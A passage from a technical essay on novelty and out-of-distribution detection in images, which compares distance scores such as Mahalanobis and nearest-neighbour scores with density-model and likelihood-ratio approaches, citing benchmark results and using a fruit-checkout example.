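This substitution covers observation novelty but not world novelty, because the encoder receives only the photograph.

The distance between two vectors also doesn't show whether the fruit or the camera has changed. Boult and colleagues let the perceptual operator change over time, so the new observation and the earlier ones may come from different cameras. Stored vectors fit that definition, since each comes from the camera in use at the time. If the shop installs a camera with warmer colours, every apple may be an observation novelty on the first morning, and the shop can't redo its record without photographing the old fruit again. Replacing the encoder is less serious if the shop kept the photographs and can encode them again.

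An encoder trained on photographs from the web has probably processed many pictures of dragon fruit. Dragon fruit can still be novel at the checkout, because its novelty depends on the minimum distance to items in the checkout's own record. The training may even help detect that novelty, if the encoder learned features that separate dragon fruit from beetroot.

### Class means and Mahalanobis distance

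Many methods replace the record with a summary. The simplest one needs labelled photographs. It computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest average:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(z) = \min_c \lVert z - \mu_c \rVert .$$

Distance to a class mean differs from the framework's measure, which is the minimum dissimilarity to anything in experience. Suppose a colour feature is 0 for red apples and 10 for green ones, so the class mean is 5. An unfamiliar yellow fruit with a value of 5 is at distance 0 from the mean but 5 from the nearest recorded apple.

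The *Mahalanobis distance* also takes into account how much normal vectors vary in each direction. Its square is

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly each feature varies around its class mean and how pairs of features vary together. All classes share one matrix, and the novelty score is the smallest value over the classes. If the features vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation before computing an ordinary distance.

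Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two independent features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (3, 0) and (0, 2) lie at Euclidean distances of 3 and 2 from the mean, so (3, 0) seems more novel. Their Mahalanobis distances are 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/0.5 = 4, which reverses the order. The point (0, 2) is extreme because the second feature rarely differs from its mean by more than 1, whereas the first often varies by 2, which makes a difference of 3 unremarkable.

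Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the dependence on units that Euclidean distance had in CartPole, because doubling every value of a feature also doubles its standard deviation. But it doesn't weight features by their importance. If the lamp above the scale has never changed, features that respond to lighting have small standard deviations, so a new bulb produces a large distance even though no price has changed.

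Lee and colleagues proposed this score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They altered each input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, computed a score at every layer and combined the scores. Most later work uses only the features that feed the final classification step.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the score often fails on novel inputs that resemble normal ones in meaning. Its remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, fits one more mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ to all the normal data, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that overall mean:

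$$s_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0).$$

Suppose a familiar apple in odd light has a squared distance of 30 from the apple mean and 24 from the overall mean, and a dragon fruit has a squared distance of 25 from its nearest class mean and 8 from the overall mean. The plain score ranks the apple as more novel, 30 to 25. The relative score subtracts the squared distance from the overall mean, and it ranks the dragon fruit as more novel, 17 to 6. Odd light moves the apple away from all normal photographs, and the subtraction cancels most of that shift. A relative score can be negative, but a dissimilarity can't be negative in the framework. Taking the exponential of every score makes them all positive without changing their order.

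### Nearest neighbours, angles and margins

Mahalanobis scores assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the feature vectors of their encoder and found that the classes did not have this shape. They went back to individual examples. Their method divides each feature vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1, and scores an input by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$:

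$$z = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert}, \qquad s_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

With $k = 1$, this score is the framework's minimum. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd photograph in the record, but it also changes what counts as familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. With that setting, an isolated new category would need about a thousand examples in the record before the next one scored as familiar, whereas the framework requires only one.

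For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

*Cosine distance*, $1 - \cos\theta$, therefore finds the same nearest neighbours. It isn't a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, while the two shorter steps add up to only 0.59. This doesn't matter here because the definitions don't use the triangle inequality. More importantly, vectors that differ only in length have distance 0, so the method loses any difference that the encoder represents through length alone.

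Rudd and colleagues introduced a further variant in *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015), which gives each stored example its own scale. As Vignotto and Engelke explain, the method takes half the distance from a stored example to examples of other classes. The smallest of these values is the example's margin. A Weibull distribution fitted to the low end of the values, with scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$, then gives the probability that a new input falls within the margin:

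$$\Psi_i(z) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert z - z_i \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right).$$

The input is novel if all of these probabilities are below a threshold. With a shape of 2, an input at distance 1 from a stored example has a probability of 0.78 if that example's scale is 2, but only 0.02 if the scale is 0.5. An input at the same distance can therefore count as familiar in one part of the feature space and novel in another.

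The exponent without its minus sign is a dissimilarity in the framework's sense. It is asymmetric because the past state sets the scale, and it also depends on the rest of the record. For example, when the shop starts selling nectarines, the margins of nearby peaches shrink, and an odd-looking peach that used to be familiar may become novel. The margins reflect the gaps between known classes, which need not match the gaps to unknown ones. In a shop that has sold only peaches and pineapples, the margin around a peach may be wide enough to include the first nectarine.

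### What the search costs

Boult and his co-authors later objected that comparing each new state with the whole record was impractical. For encoded images, the storage and computation required are easy to estimate. ResNet-50, an encoder widely used in these experiments, produces 2,048 numbers per photograph. At four bytes per number, the vectors for all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs take up about 10.5 gigabytes. Comparing one new vector with all of them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications.

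A graphics processor can do this search quickly. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image with the full record, against 7.0 for a method that only reads the classifier's output, so the search took about 3 milliseconds. But search time and memory grow in proportion to the size of the record, and a record of a billion photographs would need about 8 terabytes.

*The Faiss library* (2024) describes widely used software that reduces the computation and storage needed by compressing the vectors and searching only part of the record. Suppose the software sorts the ImageNet vectors into 1,000 groups of similar size and searches only the 10 groups whose centres are closest to the new vector. This takes about 28 million multiplications, including the comparison with the centres, or roughly 1% of the full search. Compressing each vector from 8,192 bytes to 64 would reduce the storage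 to about 82 megabytes.

A partial search can miss the true nearest neighbour and so overestimate the minimum distance. This can cause a familiar input to be classified as novel, but never a novel input as familiar. Compression changes the distances themselves, so it can cause both kinds of error.

Keeping a random sample of the record is simpler still. With 1% of the ImageNet photographs, and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, Sun and colleagues' method detected novel images almost as well as it did with all of them. But ImageNet has over a thousand photographs of most categories, so a 1% sample contains around a dozen of each. If the shop has sold only one dragon fruit, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of omitting it.

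Class summaries reduce storage and computation further. A thousand class means and one covariance matrix fit into about 25 megabytes, and scoring an input takes about 6 million multiplications. Sun and colleagues nonetheless measured 35.8 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score, probably because the original version also processes several layers and alters the input. As a compromise, the Extreme Value Machine can keep a fixed number of examples per class, called extreme vectors, that together best summarise the class (*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, 2017).

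### Near and far tests

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods with ImageNet as the normal data. Researchers commonly divide its novel images into *near* and *far* sets. The near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain categories that resemble those of ImageNet. The far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surfaces) and OpenImage-O (assorted objects). As *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out, such evaluations fix the normal and the novel data in advance, so the dataset labels act as the oracle. These labels are sometimes wrong because most of the novel sets contain some images of ImageNet categories, though NINCO's creators removed such images.

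Papers that use the benchmark usually treat normal inputs as the positive class. Their "false positive rate", which would be clearer as "miss rate", is therefore the share of *novel* inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. A user can set this threshold from normal data alone, but it falsely flags the other 5% of normal inputs as novel.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested distance scores on 44 encoders trained to classify ImageNet. They modified the Mahalanobis distance by first dividing every feature vector by its length, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbours. The table gives average miss rates in per cent for three encoders of similar size.

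| Score | ConvNeXtV2-B, near / far | SwinV2-B, near / far | DeiT3-B, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-th nearest neighbour (normalized) | 50 / 19 | 70 / 20 | 63 / 25 |
| Mahalanobis | 42 / 14 | 70 / 23 | 63 / 25 |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 35 / 12 | 47 / 13 | 51 / 20 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41 / 16 | 61 / 21 | 59 / 24 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 38 / 15 | 48 / 19 | 50 / 21 |

Every score misses at least twice as many near novelties as far ones. With ConvNeXtV2-B, the normalized Mahalanobis score missed 1.3% of the iNaturalist images and 46.9% of those in SSB-hard, a range that a single average doesn't show. On SSB-hard, the best score for each of the three encoders was something other than these distances. The lead was at most one percentage point for two encoders, but with SwinV2-B a score computed from the classifier's outputs missed 47.8%, while normalized Mahalanobis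 missed 62.0%.

A larger version of ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest miss rate on NINCO, 18.4%. A checkout with that miss rate would miss nearly one new fruit in five.

Near tests are more relevant for a shop, where the next unknown item is far more likely to be another fruit than a photograph of wallpaper. Researchers also have to decide how to treat familiar things that look different. OpenOOD v1.5 has a "full-spectrum" setting, which tests how well a method detects new categories while tolerating changes in familiar ones. In this setting, an apple photographed in fog should pass as normal. A distance that responds strongly to fog could do well in the standard setting and badly in this one, so the two settings in effect require different dissimilarity functions.

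### Large pretrained encoders

The encoders in the table had learned the ImageNet categories from labels. To avoid labelling fruit, a shop might prefer an encoder that somebody else has trained. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several such encoders without further training. With nearest-neighbour scores, DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images, did far better than the others, though its performance could still be improved.

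In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested three sizes of its successor, DINOv3. They fitted a single mean and covariance to all the normal images, so they needed no labels. With 200 ImageNet categories as the normal data, the AUROC on NINCO was 0.70 for the small encoder, 0.80 for the medium and 0.91 for the large. On SSB-hard it was 0.71, 0.80 and 0.87. Even with the large encoder, a random SSB-hard image scored lower than a random normal image about one time in seven.

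The smallest encoder nearly solved the far tests. With small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) as the normal data and pictures of house numbers as the novel data, its AUROC was 0.997. The large encoder scored slightly lower, at 0.983, so a bigger encoder doesn't improve every comparison.

Barkley and colleagues also ran a more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the feature vectors. On the two near tests, the average gap between this detector and the Mahalanobis score was 0.093 with the small encoder, 0.037 with the medium one and 0.005 with the large one. They found a similar pattern in text with the language model Qwen3, and concluded that the choice of detector matters less as encoders grow.

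That conclusion rests on two detectors and a few families of encoders, and Müller and Hein's results suggest that it doesn't hold for all distances. With their best encoder, a large model called EVA02, the average miss rate was 17.7% for normalized Mahalanobis, 19.7% for plain Mahalanobis, 21.1% for relative Mahalanobis and 25.8% for nearest neighbours. These differences are smaller than for many weaker encoders, but the miss rate for nearest neighbours was still about 46% higher than for normalized Mahalanobis.

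### The ranking changes with the encoder

Normalizing the length of feature vectors can matter more than the choice of distance. Sun and colleagues found that skipping this step raised the miss rate of their nearest-neighbour method by 61 percentage points, to nearly 100%. Their encoder gave normal images longer feature vectors than novel ones, so two normal images could be further apart than a normal image and a novel one.

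Müller and Hein show that this pattern is not general, but that vector length makes the Mahalanobis score less reliable too. If the features of a class followed a normal distribution in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. In SwinV2-B they vary widely, both within and between classes. The novelty score therefore rises with a vector's length, whether or not the image is novel. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so a checkout with a covered camera might report nothing unusual. On 17 sets of simple synthetic images, the plain score with SwinV2-B missed at least 10% of the images in ten sets. After normalization, it did so in none.

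Normalization reduced the average Mahalanobis miss rate across the 44 encoders from 42.5% to 34.9%. For one version of ResNet-50, the rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. But it rose for three encoders, including from 21.0% to 23.9% for a large vision transformer that had been one of the best without normalization. Two of the three already produced vectors with well-behaved lengths, so there was little for normalization to correct.

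Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat normalization as a matter of degree. They divide each vector by a power of its length,

$$\varphi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}},$$

so that $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it length 1. The best value varied between encoders and between sets of novel images, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They therefore choose $\beta$ for each encoder from the shape of the normal data, without any novel images. Over 12 encoders, the average miss rate was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with full normalization and 35.3% with their rule. The improvement is real but small, and much smaller than the differences between encoders, whose miss rates under full normalization ranged from 27% to 45%.

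Which distance works better also depends on the encoder. With a standard ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues found an average miss rate of 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. Müller and Hein found the opposite order across their 44 encoders, with 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.5% for Mahalanobis, even before normalizing the Mahalanobis features. The two studies used partly different novel images, but the order also varied within Müller and Hein's results, where nearest neighbours did far better than plain Mahalanobis with one ResNet-50 and worse with ConvNeXtV2-B.

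Results also vary between encoders with the same architecture. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different procedures. The type of novel image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of method and encoder accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. Several of the methods with the best average rank did best on the original version of ResNet-50, on which researchers had probably developed them. Nearest-neighbour and relative Mahalanobis scores were among the more stable methods. Classification accuracy was not a reliable guide to detection performance, since training procedures that raised accuracy above the original level often made detection slightly worse.

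### Has anyone found the metric?

An encoder, a layer, a normalization and a distance together fully specify a dissimilarity function for images, and a computer can evaluate it in milliseconds. To that extent, the complaint that the framework offers nothing concrete for images is out of date.

However, no single combination is best across the benchmarks, and a user has to choose one before seeing any novelty. Results from other encoders are some help, but less so when the data is of a different kind. Normalized Mahalanobis was the best of 16 methods for 30 of Müller and Hein's 44 encoders, so it is a sensible first choice for another encoder trained on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that it was most often the best method on ImageNet, in 34% of comparisons.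 With smaller datasets, it usually beat plain Mahalanobis but rarely reached the leading group.

They also tried to predict which methods would suit an encoder from the geometry of its normal features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. They trained the predictor on one type of network and used it to shortlist methods for another, closely related type. The average gap between the best method on the shortlist and the best available method was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed choice. But on 47 ImageNet encoders, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

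Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's study also shows how hard it is to judge a learned distance without using another one. They sorted the novel datasets into near, middle and far by measuring distances in the feature space of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order, so the sorting is reproducible. But they warn that CLIP may be less faithful for fine distinctions, such as those between species of flower or between an intact part and a scratched one. A shop that sorts apples by variety needs similarly fine distinctions.

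## Can a density model serve instead of a distance?

A user who can't choose a distance can instead fit a probability density $p$ to the photographs on record and call a new photograph novel if its density is low. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it is high where the model assigns a lot of probability to a small region. The usual novelty score is $-\log p(x)$, and researchers call $p(x)$ the *likelihood* of the input.

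The framework has room for this, since Boult and colleagues allow statistical measures as dissimilarities and let them depend on experience. If $p_E$ is the density fitted to the observations in the record $E$, one can set

$$D_o(w,w') = \frac{1}{p_E(P(w'))} .$$

This function ignores the earlier state $w$, so every state on record gives the same value and taking the minimum changes nothing. One evaluation of the model replaces the comparison with every stored photograph, so the amount of computation does not grow with the record. But a single earlier example of a rare fruit is no longer enough to make the next one count as familiar.

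The squared Mahalanobis distance is, apart from constants, the negative log-density of a Gaussian, and a point's nearest neighbours are far away where the density is low. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore regard many distance scores as stand-ins for densities.

### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

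Some neural networks that generate images can also compute an image's density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether these densities detect novelty. Their main model, Glow, is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Because it is invertible, it gives an exact density for every image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to compute densities for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

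The results are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the 3,072 numbers in an image, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. The gap is about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model and several other pairs of datasets, such as pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Treating high likelihood as the sign of novelty would not help, because a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, as expected.

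Data other than images are also affected. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on the genomes of known bacteria, and its likelihoods barely separated these genomes from those of unknown bacteria (AUROC 0.626). *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that artificially smoothed recordings of brain activity received higher likelihoods than normal ones. This reversal is rare in tabular data, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

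### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Much of the explanation lies in *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For normal data from a source $P$, novel data from a source $Q$ and a model $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p) + H(Q) - H(P),$$

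where $H$ is the entropy and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left-hand side should be positive if likelihood is to detect novelty. Suppose the normal data follow a standard normal distribution, the model is perfect, and the novel data have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ is 1.81, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$ is 0 and the entropy difference is −2.30, which gives −0.50. The novel data have the higher average log-likelihood even though the model contains no error, and with 1,000 independent numbers per input the gap grows to about 500.

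Images of house numbers on plain walls vary less from pixel to pixel than images of animals and trucks. When Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the house numbers, with a standard deviation of only about 1% of the pixel range, the AUROC rose from near 0 to near 1. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood correlates closely with the size of an image after PNG compression, and that images of a single colour get especially high likelihoods. A likelihood in bits is a code length, so these models behave much like the general-purpose compressors that failed as universal distances. In the bacterial genomes, the likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new.

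### Typicality

A distribution may almost never produce samples near its densest point. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the origin, where its density is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, times its density at a distance of 31.6. Yet about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. A sample's squared length is the sum of the squares of 1,000 standard normal numbers. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages 1,000, and a typical length is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. The region near the origin has so little volume that it holds almost no probability, despite its high density.

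Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of $M$ images the score is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right| ,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. The threshold comes from batches drawn repeatedly from held-back normal images. For a single point in the Gaussian example, the score is $\tfrac12\,\big|\lVert x\rVert^2 - 1000\big|$. That is 500 at the origin, but below 45 for about 95% of samples.

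With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. When the team trained Glow on ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 2% of batches of two, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. For Glow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images had nearly the same distribution, so no batch size would have helped.

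One variant maps each image to the flow's Gaussian latent vector and measures how far that vector lies from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. When the normal data were clothing images, it failed to flag any batch of handwritten digits. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) suggests that such a test may need a far more accurate model than is needed to generate plausible images. It also notes that typical sets are hard to define beyond simple cases such as independent components.

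### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Ren and colleagues compare two models instead. They train the main model $p$ on normal data and a background model $p_b$ on the same data with some entries randomly replaced, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy most of the meaningful structure but leave general statistics such as the share of dark pixels. Written so that higher means more novel, the score is

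$$s(x) = \log p_b(x) - \log p(x) .$$

Suppose a photograph of a dragon fruit on a plain background takes 5,000 bits under the main model and 5,200 under the background model. A photograph of an apple in a cluttered scene takes 8,000 bits under the main model and 9,000 under the background model. The apple is more novel by plain likelihood. But the main model saves 1,000 bits over the background model on the apple and only 200 on the dragon fruit, so the ratio ranks the dragon fruit as more novel. With clothing as the normal data and digits as the novel data, using the ratio instead of plain likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. Ren and colleagues tuned the replacement rate on a third dataset of novel images, which a shop doesn't have, but they also show that simulated novelties can be used for tuning.

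The complexity correction subtracts the compressed size of the image, $L(x)$ bits, from $-\log_2 p(x)$. The result is again a likelihood ratio, with a background density proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several such corrections as likelihood-ratio tests against an assumed distribution of novel inputs. That assumption can be wrong, and *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio widens the average gap between normal and novel data only if the background model gives novel data higher likelihoods than normal data.

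Kim and Yoon compared the repairs on a single flow, ResFlow. The table gives the AUROC, with the normal dataset named first in each column.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | FashionMNIST / MNIST | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Typicality (likelihood) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
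| Typicality (distance from sphere) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Feature similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Each repair largely fixes the best-known failure but falls below chance on at least one other pair. The failure also depends on the model. With clothing and digits, plain likelihood reached 0.88 here, compared with 0.091 for the model that Ren and colleagues used.

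The score in the last row is the highest cosine similarity between the new image and any stored one, computed with an encoder trained on ImageNet. It uses no density and amounts to the framework's minimum with cosine distance. It beat plain likelihood and all the repairs on nine of the ten pairs in the study, but the comparison favours it because the other scores did not use a pretrained encoder.

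Kim and Yoon's own method adds more noise to an image the less it resembles the stored ones, then uses a flow to compute the noisy image's likelihood. The method worked about equally well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, so most of the useful information came from the similarity. The flow can help when the similarity is poor. In a test with artificial similarities that reached an AUROC of 0.76 on their own, adding the flow raised it to 0.82.

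### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection that would apply even to an exact model. The same photographs can be represented by different numbers, and their densities depend on the representation.

In one dimension, let $z = f(x)$ for a smooth, increasing function $f$. The probability that $x$ falls in a short interval of length $dx$ is $p_X(x)\,dx$. In the new coordinate that interval has length $f'(x)\,dx$, and the probability of falling in it is $p_Z(z)\,f'(x)\,dx$. Both expressions describe the same event, so they are equal, and

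$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)} .$$

Density falls where the function stretches the line and rises where it compresses it. Now let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution and let $f$ be its cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, which gives the probability of a value below $x$. The slope of $\Phi$ is the normal density itself, so

$$p_Z(\Phi(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)} = 1$$

for every $x$. In the original coordinate, the density at 0 is about 3,000 times the density at 4. In the new one, the two points become 0.5 and 0.99997 and have equal density. No information has been lost, since $\Phi$ is invertible, but a density threshold can no longer single out the 4. A typicality test can't either, because every point now has exactly the average log-density.

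Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible map can give points almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, a map can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder so that its features follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which points have low density.

Milder maps of this kind are common. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a camera stores its square root instead, the density at a brightness of 0.81 rises ninefold relative to the density at 0.01.

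Zhang and colleagues, who proved that every score has blind spots, attribute the reversals to errors in the models. If the distributions of normal and novel images don't overlap, an exact model gives novel images a density of zero, which stays zero under any change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap. Their reply is sufficient for the models in use, because those models give every possible image a nonzero density.

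A user could also reject Le Lan and Dinh's premise that a verdict should be the same in all coordinates, since the task may give a reason to prefer some coordinates over others. Their criticism would then apply only to users who adopt pixels or features without such a reason, which they say is the usual practice.

Distances are open to the same criticism. The points 0 and 1 are as far apart as 3 and 4, but after the map $\Phi$ the first gap is about 260 times the second. One can keep the original distances by converting the points back before measuring, but one can also keep the original density as the score. Both require choosing which coordinates to use. Densities are safer when only the units change, because this divides all densities by the same number and preserves their order, whereas rescaling one feature can change which stored example is nearest.

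A fixed encoder amounts to such a choice of coordinates, except that it also discards information, so some different photographs get the same features. Once the encoder is fixed, every photograph has a definite density, but another encoder that keeps the same information could rank the photographs differently. For example, Janiak and colleagues' rescaling of feature vectors is invertible for exponents below 1, yet it changed how many novelties the Mahalanobis score missed. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the problem remains even if the features contain only what matters for the task.

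Likelihood ratios avoid this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But they require a background density, which means guessing what novelties look like. Using a plain density assumes that novelties are spread evenly. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by density is optimal under this assumption, since the best possible score is the ratio of the novel density to the normal one. Whether novelties are spread evenly also depends on the coordinates. In the example above, novelties spread evenly over $z$ follow the standard normal distribution in $x$, just like the normal data, so no score could detect them.

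### Densities fitted to features

The practical question is whether densities work better on an encoder's features than on pixels. Järve and colleagues fitted a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise step by step, to the features of a ResNet-18 classifier. Running the noise removal in reverse maps each feature vector to a point in a standard Gaussian. The vector's density is then calculated from the Gaussian density at that point and how much the mapping stretches the space. They also tried simpler models, including a *Gaussian mixture*, which adds up several Gaussian distributions, and a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump of density on every stored example. The table gives the AUROC on near and far tests.

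| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Diffusion model, full density | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| Diffusion model, Gaussian part only | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.71 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.51 |

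On CIFAR-10 the reversal disappeared. The full density separated house numbers from normal images with an AUROC of 0.93, slightly above the nearest-neighbour score on the same features. With 200 ImageNet categories, the diffusion model was close to chance on the near tests and did worse than a single Gaussian that ignored correlations between features. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or needed longer training. It had already trained for about 19 hours on a GPU, while the single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop chip. In all four columns, the score improved when they left out the term for the stretching of space, through which coordinates affect density.

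Cook and colleagues had earlier fitted normalizing flows to features, but Järve and colleagues note that Cook's group did not compare the flows with the leading methods on the OpenOOD benchmark.

Better encoders help densities as well as distances. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits diffusion models to the features of several pretrained encoders, because different encoders respond to different kinds of change. It takes the smallest of several p-values and corrects for the greater chance of finding a small one among several. If the smallest of three independent p-values is 0.02, for example, the corrected value is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 0.06. The method reaches an AUROC of at least 0.94 on four benchmarks.

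### Testing a whole dataset

Typicality tests became much stronger with larger batches, and some recent methods score only whole batches. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares batches using the likelihoods at many points inside a density model instead of a single overall likelihood. A pseudo-metric can be zero for distinct items.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, present SPARKER, which tests whether a dataset differs from a reference dataset known to be free of anomalies. It doesn't fit a density to either one. It estimates the logarithm of the ratio between them directly, as a sum of a few bumps:

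$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i\,\frac{k_i(x)^2}{\sum_j k_j(x)}, \qquad k_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each kernel $k_i$ has a location $\mu_i$ and a height $a_i$, and all share a width $\sigma$. Where only one kernel is active, a value of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) means that the new dataset is twice as dense there as the reference. The procedure is as follows:

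1. Place the kernels, usually five, at randomly chosen data points with a height of zero.
2. Adjust heights and locations to fit the ratio. Kernels with positive heights move towards points of the new dataset and away from reference points. Dividing by the sum of all kernels makes them repel each other, so they settle in different regions.
3. Shrink the width during training. Wide kernels can find a distant anomaly, and narrow ones can isolate it.
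4. Compute a likelihood-ratio statistic at several widths and combine the results into one p-value, by comparison with 300 datasets drawn from anomaly-free data.

Using few kernels matters because a more flexible model would also fit chance fluctuations in normal data, so a real anomaly would have to be larger to stand out. The true ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the estimate does, because the kernels are round only in the chosen feature space.

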